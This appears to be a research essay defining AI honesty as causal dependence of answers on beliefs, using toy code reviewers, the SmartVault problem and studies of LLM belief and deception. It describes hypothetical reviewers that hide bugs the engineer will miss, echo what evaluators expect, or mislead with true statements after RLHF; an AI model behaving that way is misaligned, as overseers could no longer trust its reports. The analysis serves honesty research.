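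The natural effects are useful averages, but they don't show that the cautious reviewer conceals every bug it expects the engineer to miss. Those are the bugs the engineer most needs it to report. Yet its total effect (0.8) and its correlation with belief (0.82) are both better than the simulator's. Honesty therefore requires the full direct effect at every value of E, not just on average.

### Effects along a path

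Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which variables the diagram includes. In a real network, a belief represented in the middle layers can affect the answer only through the later layers. If researchers held all activity in those later layers fixed, even the translator's belief would have no effect on the answer.

Pearl deals with this by defining effects that travel along chosen paths. Suppose that the reviewer first forms a draft, W, and then writes its answer from the draft. The belief affects the draft, but it also affects the evaluator model, which may affect the draft in turn. To measure the effect of the path from belief to draft to answer:

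1. Note the value that E takes when B = 0.
2. Change B to 1, and let the draft respond to the new belief.
3. Wherever the draft uses E, supply the old value from step 1.
4. Let the answer follow from the new draft, and compare it with the answer for B = 0.

The translator's answer changes from 0 to 1. The simulator's answer does not change, because its draft uses only E. This procedure switches off connections instead of fixing whole variables, so the draft can vary while the route through the evaluator model is blocked.

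This is usually impossible with patients. To find out how much aspirin an untreated man would take under treatment, a doctor would have to treat him, and then he would no longer be untreated. Pearl shows that population data cannot determine the averages for some paths, even when the causal diagram is simple. But a researcher can run the same network on the same code as many times as necessary and insert activity from one run into another.

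The definition thus needs the effect of belief along every route that does not pass through the evaluator model. An evaluator model may still affect the wording, for example when a system explains a diagnosis to a child in simple words, provided that it doesn't change what the answer asserts.

### What the answer asserts

The liar's direct effect is −1 at every value of E, so its belief controls its answer completely. An engineer who knew its rule could recover its beliefs by reversing each report. The liar is dishonest because it asserts something other than what it believes.

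When a question has only two answers, the sign of the effect is enough to rule out answers that depend on the AI's beliefs but contradict them, but most questions have more than two. A reviewer that believes the bug is in line 12 might report line 40, and would report some other wrong line if it believed something else, like the SmartVault reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. The definition therefore has to require that the AI assert what it believes, which restores the matching definition as one condition among several.

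*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition more precise by defining an "honesty bug". A system has an honesty bug if its explicit claim about some proposition differs from its own judgment in a context that requires faithful communication. An AI that claims to be a villager while playing a werewolf in a party game has no honesty bug, because the game doesn't require faithful communication. The relevant judgment is the one the system holds when it makes its final claim, so changing its mind while reasoning doesn't make a system dishonest.

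Xiao and colleagues count only explicit claims, not omissions, implied claims or differences in confidence. This keeps the boundary clear but excludes what Liang and colleagues call paltering, misleading someone with true statements. In one of their examples, a shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant recommends the cheapest model it knows has one, at $302. After RLHF, it recommends a $268 model whose filter type is missing from the assistant's table, saying it "may meet your requirement" and praising how easy it is to empty. The loss to the shopper associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale after RLHF, while the loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed.

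To catch this, the asserted content would have to include what a reasonable listener would take from the answer, and people don't always agree on what that is. When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to identify paltering and other kinds of bullshit, the raters scored between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The dependence definition works with either a narrow or a broad notion of content, but anyone applying it has to choose one.

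### Other influences, and the range of situations

A belief can have the right direct effect on an answer while something else distorts the answer. Suppose the engineer asks for the probability of a bug, and the reviewer states its own probability but adds 0.1 whenever it expects the engineer to suspect one. If its belief rises from 0.3 to 0.5 with E held fixed, its answer rises by 0.2, as it should. But when its belief is 0.3, it answers 0.3 to one engineer and 0.4 to another. The definition must therefore also require that nothing else alter the content once the belief is fixed. Real systems make random slips, so in practice this requirement needs a tolerance, such as one altered answer in a thousand.

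"Nothing else" can't be taken literally. If someone cuts the power halfway through an answer, or sets the network's activity to values that no input could produce, the answer will change, but nobody will think the system less honest. Another reviewer might report its own belief about short functions but, for long programs, report what it expects the engineer to think. A claim of honesty therefore has to state the range of situations it covers, such as all questions about bugs in programs of up to 500 lines, under any instructions that users can type.

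The range must also include cases that a dishonest AI would fail. If it contained only code that the AI believes to be sound, the reviewer that always says "sound" would pass. If it contained only cases where the AI expects the engineer to agree with it, the simulator would pass.

### Two causes at once

An eager reviewer reports a bug if it believes there is one *or* expects the engineer to think so. In 40% of cases both are true, and either would have been enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Removing only the belief or only the expectation would not change the report. A simple test that counts a factor as a cause only if the report would not have occurred without it would therefore rule out both, which can't be right.

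Pearl's definition of a controlled direct effect avoids this result. It requires only that changing the belief changes the answer at *some* setting of the other variables. E = 0 is such a setting here, so the belief counts as a cause. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by the philosopher McCain describes a similar move in the theory of knowledge. McCain holds that an account of causation in terms of interventions can explain what it is to believe something on the basis of evidence, while avoiding problems with overdetermination.

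Honesty requires that an answer depend on belief in *every* setting, since dependence in only some setting is too weak. The eager reviewer fails this requirement because with E = 1 it reports a bug whatever it believes. This is harsh when the reviewer does believe there is a bug. But if a truthful witness has been paid to say the same thing, and would have said it for the money alone, the jury learns nothing from her about what she saw. The stronger requirement fits the purpose of the definition, which is to tell people when they can rely on answers they cannot check.

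Overdetermination doesn't undermine honesty when both causes carry the same belief. The Claude model that added 36 and 59 used two parallel paths, and a network might likewise send a belief to its output by two routes, so that damaging either one leaves the answer unchanged. Changing the belief itself would still change what both routes carry. But an experimenter who alters only one copy of the belief may see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the belief.

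### The right words by a fluke

Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realizes that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

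The same problem arises in the theory of knowledge, over what makes a reason the one *for which* a person holds a belief. The obvious theory of this relation, called the basing relation, is that the reason has to cause the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, deviant causal chains are the most common objection to causal theories of basing. Honesty resembles basing, but it relates a belief to an answer rather than a reason to a belief.

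Suppose the code reviewer's belief that there is a bug causes a surge of activity that scrambles the last layers of the network, and the scrambled layers happen to output "there is a bug". Without the belief there is no surge, and the reviewer answers that the code is sound. The reviewer's direct effect is 1 at every value of E, and its answers always match its beliefs. But it isn't reporting its belief, just as the climber didn't choose to drop his companion.

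Blake-Turner notes in a guide to this debate that defenders of causal theories have begun to appeal to dispositions. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a simple dispositional theory: a person bases a belief on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. This condition isn't quite enough for answers, because even the scrambled reviewer would stop reporting a bug if it stopped believing there was one.

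The difference appears when the belief can vary in more detail. If the reviewer believed that the bug was in line 40 instead of line 12, or that there were two bugs, a route that reports the belief would produce a different answer, but the surge would produce the same four words. Similarly, if the climber had wanted to lower the other man gently onto a ledge, his nerves would still have loosened his hands. To exclude flukes, the range has to include many different beliefs about the subject and questions that bring out the differences, and the content of the answer has to follow the content of the belief across all of them.

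A sceptic could imagine a surge that happened to produce the right words for every belief in the range, and it is hard to say what would make such a surge a fluke. It would be a strange mechanism for reporting beliefs, but it would report them, and the definition allows any mechanism. Many philosophers would not accept just any mechanism in the case of human action, where the agent's control over what he does seems to matter as well. Bondy describes another theory of basing, on which the person must regard the reason as a good one. A similar condition on honesty would require the AI to regard its belief as a reason for its answer, which would exclude a direct translator that reports on the vault without representing its own workings.

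### Uncertain beliefs

So far the reviewer has simply believed or disbelieved that there was a bug, but systems usually have degrees of confidence. Friedl and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent might interpret a question about a quantity it is unsure of. Suppose the engineer asks how many bugs a program has, and the AI assigns a probability of 0.4 to none, 0.3 to one and 0.3 to five.

| What the question asks for | Honest answer |
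|---|---|
| A number the AI believes to be right | There isn't one |
| Its probability for each number | 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Its expected number | 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.8 |
| Its best guess | None |

One belief state thus supports four different honest answers, and answering only "none" would badly mislead an engineer who wanted the expected number. The believed content must therefore be a function of both the belief state and the question. This function should return "I don't know" when the system has no view on the matter.

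An honest AI has to change its answer only when a change in its beliefs calls for a different answer. Suppose an honest reviewer gives its best guess about whether some code has a bug. If the probability it assigns to a bug rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it will still answer that there is one.

When the question does ask for a probability, the size of belief's effect on the answer matters as well as its direction. A reviewer that always hedges by moving its probability halfway to 0.5 states 0.7 when it believes 0.9, and 0.3 when it believes 0.1. Its statements correlate perfectly with its beliefs and would pass any test that measured only correlation, but a change of 0.8 in its belief changes its statement by only 0.4.

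### The teacher who doesn't believe the lesson

Lackey (2007) argues in *Norms of Assertion* that a speaker can properly assert something she does not know. One of her examples is Stella, a devout teacher who believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognizes that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against creationism and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. Most readers feel that Stella does nothing wrong in asserting what she does not believe.

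If B is Stella's belief about human origins, it has no direct effect on her lesson, since she would teach the same thing if she lost her faith. Her lesson comes from her judgment of the evidence and would change if that judgment did. On a plain reading, the dependence definition therefore counts her statement as dishonest.

Philosophers have tried to explain such cases away. In *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, Tebben recounts that John Turri gave people stories like Stella's and found that they mostly took the speaker to believe what she said, even when the story stated that she didn't. Tebben replies that these readers rejected part of the story, so their reactions don't settle what to say about a speaker who really lacks the belief. Turri has also suggested that Stella speaks for the educational establishment, much as an advertising writer speaks for a toothpaste company. Pascal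 Engel proposes that such speakers *accept* what they assert without believing it, meaning that they are willing to reason from it.

The most natural solution to the classroom case is to reinterpret the question. Pupils in a biology lesson want to know what the science supports, and Stella does believe that it supports evolution. If that is the question, her lesson reports her belief about the answer and would change if that belief changed. An AI that answers "the evidence favours X" can be honest in the same way, provided it makes clear that it is reporting what the evidence supports.

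Tebben's own example is harder for the dependence definition. Bruno is depressed and believes that his life will be miserable, but he knows that this belief comes from his illness. He considers his loving family and stable job and, earnestly trying to tell his wife the truth, says that a happy future lies ahead. He represents no institution, and his wife wants to know what will happen, not what the evidence favours. The dependence definition counts Bruno's statement as dishonest, but we clearly would not ordinarily describe him that way.

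One reason to accept this cost for an AI is that, if one of its states sums up the evidence and another guides its actions, the people who depend on it need to know about the one that guides its actions. Bruno's wife gets a sensible forecast, but she would be wrong to plan on him acting like a man who expects to be happy. The summary of the evidence could instead be treated as the real belief, but whether it should be depends on what counts as a belief in a machine.

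### The definition in full

No single source states all these conditions, so the account below is a reconstruction. The treatment of effects and paths comes from Pearl, and the comparison of asserted with believed content comes from Friedl and colleagues and from Xiao and colleagues. The requirement that the belief lead to the answer by a suitable route comes from the literature on action and basing.

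*A system answers honestly over a stated range of situations if, throughout that range, the content it asserts is the content that its current belief supports as an answer to the question, because the belief determines that content by a route that does not pass through its evaluator model, and nothing else changes the content while the belief stays the same.*

In symbols, the system is honest over a range S if

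c(A(b, v, q)) = h(b, q) for every combination of b, v and q in S.

- q is the question, and b is the belief state when the system answers.
- v gives the values of everything outside the routes that carry the belief to the answer. It includes the evaluator model and any other influence on the answer.
- A(b, v, q) is the answer that results when an intervention sets the belief to b and holds everything in v fixed, while the routes from belief to answer are free to respond.
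- c gives the content that an answer asserts, and h gives the content that a belief state supports as an answer to a question.

The set of situations S must include belief states that require different answers, in enough detail to reveal when an answer matches a belief only by chance. S must also pair each belief state with different values of the evaluator model. An individual answer is honest if a system that meets the dependence condition gives it in a situation within S.

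For the code reviewers, the believed content is just B, so the condition is that A = B for all four combinations of B and E:

| Reviewer | B = 0, E = 0 | B = 0, E = 1 | B = 1, E = 0 | B = 1, E = 1 | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Simulator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Liar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Cautious (both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
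| Eager (either) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The simulator, the cautious reviewer and the eager reviewer go wrong only in the two middle columns, where the AI expects the engineer to disagree with it. Those columns make up a fifth of all cases with the example's probabilities. If the engineer seldom disagreed, they would almost never occur unless someone intervened to produce them.

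## What must a machine belief be for this definition to work?

The dependence definition requires an answer to come from a belief, so it needs a way to tell which of a system's internal states are beliefs. If a belief were whatever state causes a system's assertions, every assertion would come from a belief and every system would be honest. The code reviewer that reports what it expects the engineer to think would qualify as honest, because its prediction of the engineer's opinion would count as its own belief about the code.

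### Beliefs inferred from answers

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, show how easily this circularity arises. They wanted to measure how strongly a language model believes a proposition p, using only the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words. Their method is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

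cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and declines to comment with probability 0.2, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Suppose an engineer asks the code reviewer whether some code is sound, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" a probability of 0.05 only because it expects the engineer to think it is. By this formula, the reviewer's credence that the code is sound is 0.95, and "yes" is an honest answer. Hofweber and colleagues accept this limitation. They call what they measure "revealed belief" and say the method fails for models that have learned to lie.

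To avoid circularity, we have to identify a belief by effects other than the assertion whose honesty is in question. The most useful effects are on what the system predicts and chooses. If the reviewer calls a function sound but avoids using it in its own programs, that choice is evidence of a belief the reviewer didn't report in its answer.

### Knowledge that improves performance

A system can contain information without believing anything. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the animals that have passed, although the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Christiano and colleagues needed to draw a similar line for the SmartVault. They wanted to be able to say of an AI that gave one answer, A, that it knew another answer, A′, was better. An appendix to their report lists informal signs of this:

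- The question is clearly about something in the world, Z, whose observable effects people roughly understand, and A and A′ are very different answers to it.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people could judge Z for themselves, if doing so improved its score.
- Z matters to the AI's task, so the best output would be different if Z were different.
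- Some feature of the AI's computation is reliably correlated with Z, and that correlation causes the AI to perform better.
- The same feature helps in the case at hand. Because of it, the AI's output scores better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would if A were right.

The requirement that the correlation cause better performance separates knowledge from tracks in the snow. Suppose that tampering with the vault's camera raises the chance that the picture flickers at midnight from 10% to 90%, and that there is tampering in half of all cases. The predictor has a feature, F, that is on when there will be tampering, and it gives a flicker a probability of 0.9 when F is on and 0.1 when F is off. The predictor is trained to reduce its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

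| Predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|
| F tracks tampering | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 |
| No such feature, so it always predicts 0.5 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |
| Someone reverses F by intervention | −(0.9 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.9) = 2.08 |

The predictor does well because F tracks tampering. A second feature, G, might also be on whenever there is tampering but have no effect on later computation. A probe could read tampering from G just as well as from F, but reversing G would leave the loss at 0.33. Only F therefore meets the requirement. This result doesn't depend on what the reporter tells the owners, so the definition isn't circular.

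Whether a representation counts as knowledge depends on whose performance we measure. On the easy cases, an evaluator simulator's representation of what the owners will think is reliably correlated with where the diamond is, and it causes the reporter to score well in training. If that score counted as performance, this representation would qualify as knowledge about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues avoid this because their criteria use the loss on the AI's original task, which in the SmartVault is predicting the footage. The criteria are harder to apply to a chatbot, since much of its training rewards the answers themselves.

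Christiano later said more briefly that a model knows the value of something if it behaves differently because of that value to get a lower loss. The model doesn't have to know that its behaviour depends on the value. He added that this is still not well defined, and that this is the main way in which the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is not well defined. He was willing to work with it anyway, because in the known failures the model obviously knows better.

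### Believing and supposing

An AI may also represent something it doesn't believe. To plan the vault's defences, it may need to work out what would happen if a thief came through the roof. Its representation of the thief then guides many predictions.

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish belief from states such as imagining by its standard of correctness. You can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, and nothing is wrong with that, but a belief that you are would be defective just because it is false. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs in this sense, even if it has an internal model of the world. Its states are supposed to help it predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that better than a true one. Such a model could acquire beliefs if developers then rewarded it for truthful answers or connected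 it to a camera. Training a model from the start on text chosen for its truth could also give it beliefs.

Rewarding truthful answers may not create the beliefs that the dependence definition needs. As Hofweber and colleagues note, one could object that human raters reward what they believe to be true. If training shaped an internal state only through those ratings, the state's standard of correctness would be the raters' opinion, so it would look more like a model of the evaluators than a belief about the world.

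The dependence definition probably doesn't need a standard of correctness, because suppositions and beliefs also differ in their effects. Supposing there is a thief on the roof affects what the AI predicts within the imagined case, while believing there is one affects what it expects the camera to show tonight and whether it locks the skylight.

### Four standards for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to be called one. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

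| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers read from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model uses the representation as a belief when it works out what to output |

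Accuracy is not enough because researchers can only test it on settled facts, and many other properties coincide with truth on those. A representation of what most Westerners believe, or of what is easy to verify online, would also score well. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that some accurate probes failed once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is not enough either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

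This is a serious problem for a definition of honesty, because "the evaluator will believe it" is a property of the same kind. If the evaluator is well informed and consistent, the AI's model of the evaluator will be accurate and coherent, and may well be uniform. We can distinguish this model from the AI's own belief only by how the AI uses it, and only if that use includes more than answering the evaluator's questions.

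One test that Herrmann and Levinstein describe doesn't meet that condition. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had a model classify statements as true or false, and altered the internal representation that seemed to encode truth. If the model's answers become less accurate, the representation helps to produce them, but this would also happen if the representation encoded what the evaluator will accept.

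A hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein is more promising. A user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to encode falsity, and the model recommends the newspaper. Nobody asked the model whether umbrellas keep people dry, so the new recommendation shows that the representation also guides its advice. An AI's choice of tools for its own work would be even better evidence, because an evaluator might also judge advice.

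The dependence definition strictly requires only one of the four conditions, use. It can't require every belief to be accurate, since a forecaster who trusts a jammed wind gauge can honestly report a false belief. Accuracy does help researchers find beliefs, though. As Herrmann and Levinstein argue, there is little point in attributing beliefs to a model unless true beliefs help explain why it performs so well.

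The definition requires some coherence because h(b, q), the content that a belief state supports as an answer, has to be reasonably stable. If a state supports "the cup is to the right of the dog" but not "the dog is to the left of the cup", an answer about the cup has no single content to match.

Uniformity is useful but not essential. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement and allow that a model might track the truth using different representations for different subjects. There is weak evidence that some models do. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between affirmative and negated sentences. Such a model could still be perfectly honest if each answer came from the relevant representation, but researchers would find its honesty much harder to check.

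### Acting as though something were true

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is hard to test whether a language model uses a given internal representation, because nobody has a good overall picture of how such a model produces its output. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, though the two produce quite different texts. Another approach defines belief by the system's choices, without reference to its internal representations.

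*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of this kind that Ward had developed with Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the proposition to be false.

Their example is a war game with two players, the signaller and the target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only it knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. It wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it cares more about not being attacked, so it pretends to be strong and defends. The target's best policy is then to attack only if it sees a retreat.

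When the signaller is weak, it defends and the target does nothing. The target would also have done nothing if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

This definition gives a sensible result for the code reviewer. Suppose the reviewer's only choice is what to tell the engineer, and it always says what the engineer will think. If the engineer is going to miss a bug, the reviewer says "sound" whether or not it has seen the bug. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which summarises the same account, points out that if an agent doesn't respond to whether a proposition is true, we can't identify its belief from its behaviour. So we can't tell from the reviewer's answers whether it believes there is a bug. If the reviewer also has to decide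 whether it will use the code, and would use it only if it had seen no bug, we can identify its belief from that decision.

However, this account doesn't capture degrees of belief. In the war game, both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the target, so it acts as though the signaller were strong whenever it thinks that more likely than not. Suppose instead that leaving a weak signaller alone is ten times as bad as attacking a strong one, and that the signaller still defends in every case. The target gives weakness a probability of 0.1, so doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and attacking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The target attacks, just as it would if it had observed weakness, so on this account it "believes" that the signaller is weak even though it thinks this unlikely. A single choice reflects both the stakes and the belief, so separating them requires several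 choices with different stakes.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Friedl and colleagues explain that representationalist philosophers take a belief to be a certain kind of internal representation, while dispositionalists define it by how the believer tends to behave. A dispositionalist can say that an AI model believes something if assuming so is the best way to predict what it will do, whatever is going on inside it.

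Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, take an openly behaviourist view. They asked models about sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". If a model said yes to the first two and also to the third, they scored its beliefs as coherent. They found that models can show fairly accurate and coherent beliefs in this sense, but they acknowledge that question-answering gives only a limited view of what a model believes. It is too limited for a definition of honesty, because a consistent liar would count as believing everything it said.

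Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a much wider range of behaviour. They ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's outputs, can predict its other outputs. If it can, they have grounds to treat the number as the model's degree of belief.

They took 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's details and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads what one player knows in a game of Werewolf, where a hidden werewolf tries to eliminate the others, and judges whether another player is the werewolf. In the third, it reads about two conditions in a social science experiment and judges which produced the higher average result.

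For each case they asked for 16 separate outputs. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating on a five-point scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient or vote to eliminate the player. One of these was a plain decision, and the other 12 specified the stakes in one of three ways. If r is 9, for example, the prompts are:

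- a threshold, which tells the model to act if the probability is above 1/(r + 1), or 10%
- costs, which make a missed case 9 times as bad as a false alarm
- a bet, which wins 9 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't.

All three lead to the same decision for anyone who simply maximises the expected score. Smolin and Wilder used four values of r, which gave thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

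Their statistical model gives each case a latent variable, z, which is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. In the version that covers all the stakes, the probability of acting is given by

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold, logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), α is a general bias towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the decision depends on z. Suppose that α is 0, β is 5 and a model's belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.2. It will order the test with a probability of 0.98 if the threshold is 10%, 0.5 if it is 20%, and 0.03 if it is 33.3%.

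These restrictions matter because one real number can in principle encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher z always make the model more likely to act and raise the probability it states. They tried a more flexible version and another with two latent numbers, but neither made detectably better predictions.

For the most capable models, a single number, z, predicted the outputs very well. The researchers inferred z from the three probability assessments and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. The concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the outputs. They stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the statistical model on two domains and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two ways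 of stating the stakes and tested it on the other.

Less capable models were much harder to predict. Their decisions still tended to follow z, but weakly and noisily, and equivalent prompts often led to different decisions. Many needed a higher z to act when the prompt described a bet than when it gave a threshold. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the less capable models have degrees of belief, but don't represent them as probabilities and then apply the stated rule to those probabilities.

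The researchers also tested how much they could learn by asking a model directly. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other outputs together. Asking directly could make beliefs easier to measure. But the prompts gave the models no particular reason to hide anything, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a model under pressure to please or deceive.

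The experiment largely addresses the circularity objection, because it ties a model's reports to its decisions. But the decisions were also replies to prompts. Suppose a model answered all 16 questions about a patient by predicting what a sensible doctor would say. A single number would predict its outputs equally well, but that number would be the imagined doctor's degree of belief.

### Can a pattern cause an answer?

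The dependence definition requires a belief that can cause an answer, and it isn't obvious that a number inferred from behaviour can cause anything.

The objection is that z only summarizes the outputs. An economist might combine people's survey answers into an index of consumer confidence. The index would help predict their answer to any one question, but it didn't cause that answer. If a model's belief is just the pattern in its behaviour, including its assertions, then saying that the belief caused an assertion adds nothing. A good fit also doesn't show that the outputs have a common cause, because the model might settle on a probability to report and then derive its decisions from the report.

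The case in favour is that scientists often treat a variable as a cause without knowing what physically underlies it. People knew that heating a sealed vessel of gas raises its pressure long before they knew that temperature comes from the motion of molecules. Countless arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, but raising the temperature still raises the pressure. Similarly, a worrying blood result would presumably raise z and shift all 16 outputs together, and we could say the model's belief had changed its answers.

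The second view seems right on a loose notion of cause, but measuring a direct effect requires a more selective intervention. The blood result changes both what the model believes about the patient and what it expects the doctor to believe, and most new evidence in a prompt will do the same. In practice, changing one without the other means altering the network's internal states.

The belief must therefore have some internal basis, though that basis needn't be a single location in the network or a single direction in its activity. It could be spread across many components and take a different form for each subject, as long as changing it changes the system's predictions and choices together.

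The behavioural approach can help find that basis. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, but suggest that their method can specify which behaviour researchers should look for a mechanism behind. A researcher could infer z from the 13 decisions alone, find the internal states that shift those decisions, and then test whether the same states determine what the model reports. This test isn't circular, because the report isn't used to identify the belief.

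### No settled belief

Sometimes the model has no belief for its answer to depend on, or forms one only while preparing to answer. To study this, Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without telling them to settle on a number. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability several times after each.

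Answers that followed the same line of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different ones. The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.5, so the line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. A belief inferred from one line of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than a belief inferred from the same line.

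The relevant beliefs are therefore those the system holds when it gives its answer, not those the same network held in another conversation or before it began to reason. Two copies of a model could start from the same prompt, reason to different conclusions and both report them honestly.

Identifying a model's beliefs from its later choices creates a difficulty, because an answer can produce the belief it appears to report. Suppose a model has no view about whether some code is sound, writes "sound" more or less at random, and then treats the code as sound because the word is now in its context. The answer matches all its later choices, but it was not honest under the dependence definition because it did not depend on a prior belief. The honest answer was "I don't know", but a tester who looked only at the later choices would find nothing wrong.

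### Conflicting beliefs

A system may also have more than one belief about the same thing. Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to expect this in models trained only to predict text. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but language models learn from text that contains a great many, so there is no reason why a model that has learned the text well should be coherent. Ward and colleagues found that a model's truthfulness could be steady over a conversation in some contexts, while in others it mirrored how the model had already been answering. Their behavioural measure can't settle whether the model's beliefs changed in those cases or only its answers. (A model that plays a character raises the further question of whose beliefs count.)

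Suppose an AI agent treats a function as faulty when repairing code, and rewrites every line that calls it. When deciding what to release, the agent treats the same function as sound and ships it. An engineer then asks whether the function has a bug. The agent has two conflicting internal states about the function, and each guides some of its choices, so each could count as its belief.

The relevant belief could be whichever one is active when the engineer asks, but it must also guide some prediction or choice in that context besides the answer. Otherwise, any state that produced the answers would qualify, even one active only while the agent is answering questions, and the definition would be circular again.

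That condition may not rule out either state. If the engineer is about to release the program, the most useful answer would be for the agent to report the state that governs releases, but the engineer wouldn't learn that the agent acts on the opposite view elsewhere. It would be better for the agent to report both. If it can't, we should call it honest only for the kinds of task in which it has a single belief. Calling it honest about bugs in general would be misleading, since it has no general view to report.

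### When the concepts do not match

Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside, but Christiano and colleagues describe several forms it could take. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict social trends from principles that don't involve individuals' beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier differences, in which the AI's representation of the world contains nothing people would recognise as concepts.

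An AI can lack a concept without lacking the related belief. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. People see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They explain the changing totals by objects, including one called D, which has a size of five and moves diagonally. The AI represents the individual cells and has no separate variable for a D.

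A direct translator can still give the probability that there is a D at a certain place. It adds up the probabilities that the AI assigns to the histories of the grid in which the right pattern of cells appears there. If the AI gives three histories probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pattern appears in the first and the last, the answer is 0.7. An evaluator simulator would use only the totals that people see.

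The function h can therefore do some computation, but the amount must be limited. An AI that stores an encrypted message has information that determines what the message says, but if it can't break the code, it has no belief about the contents. The best test still seems to be whether the difference already affects what the AI predicts or does. An AI that models a room as atoms has a belief about how many people are there if the number affects, for example, whether it expects the door to open. If the contents of the encrypted message don't affect anything the AI storing it predicts or does, a translator that cracked the code would be discovering the contents, not reporting the AI's belief about them.

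In other cases the translation is in doubt. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask the AI whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues lean towards "yes", because something real produces the pattern that these people call miasma. If a poisoner had made all ten guests ill, the answer should be "no", even though the people might see the same pattern. But one could also say that an AI that knows miasma doesn't exist would be dishonest to answer "yes" in either case. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a philosophical problem and wouldn't count either answer as a clear failure.

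Friedl and colleagues raised the case where the AI's model has no counterpart to the variable in question. The dependence definition gives an answer in this case only if h does. For example, h could return "nothing in my model corresponds to that", which would be honest if it came from the AI's model and not from a guess about what would satisfy the questioner.

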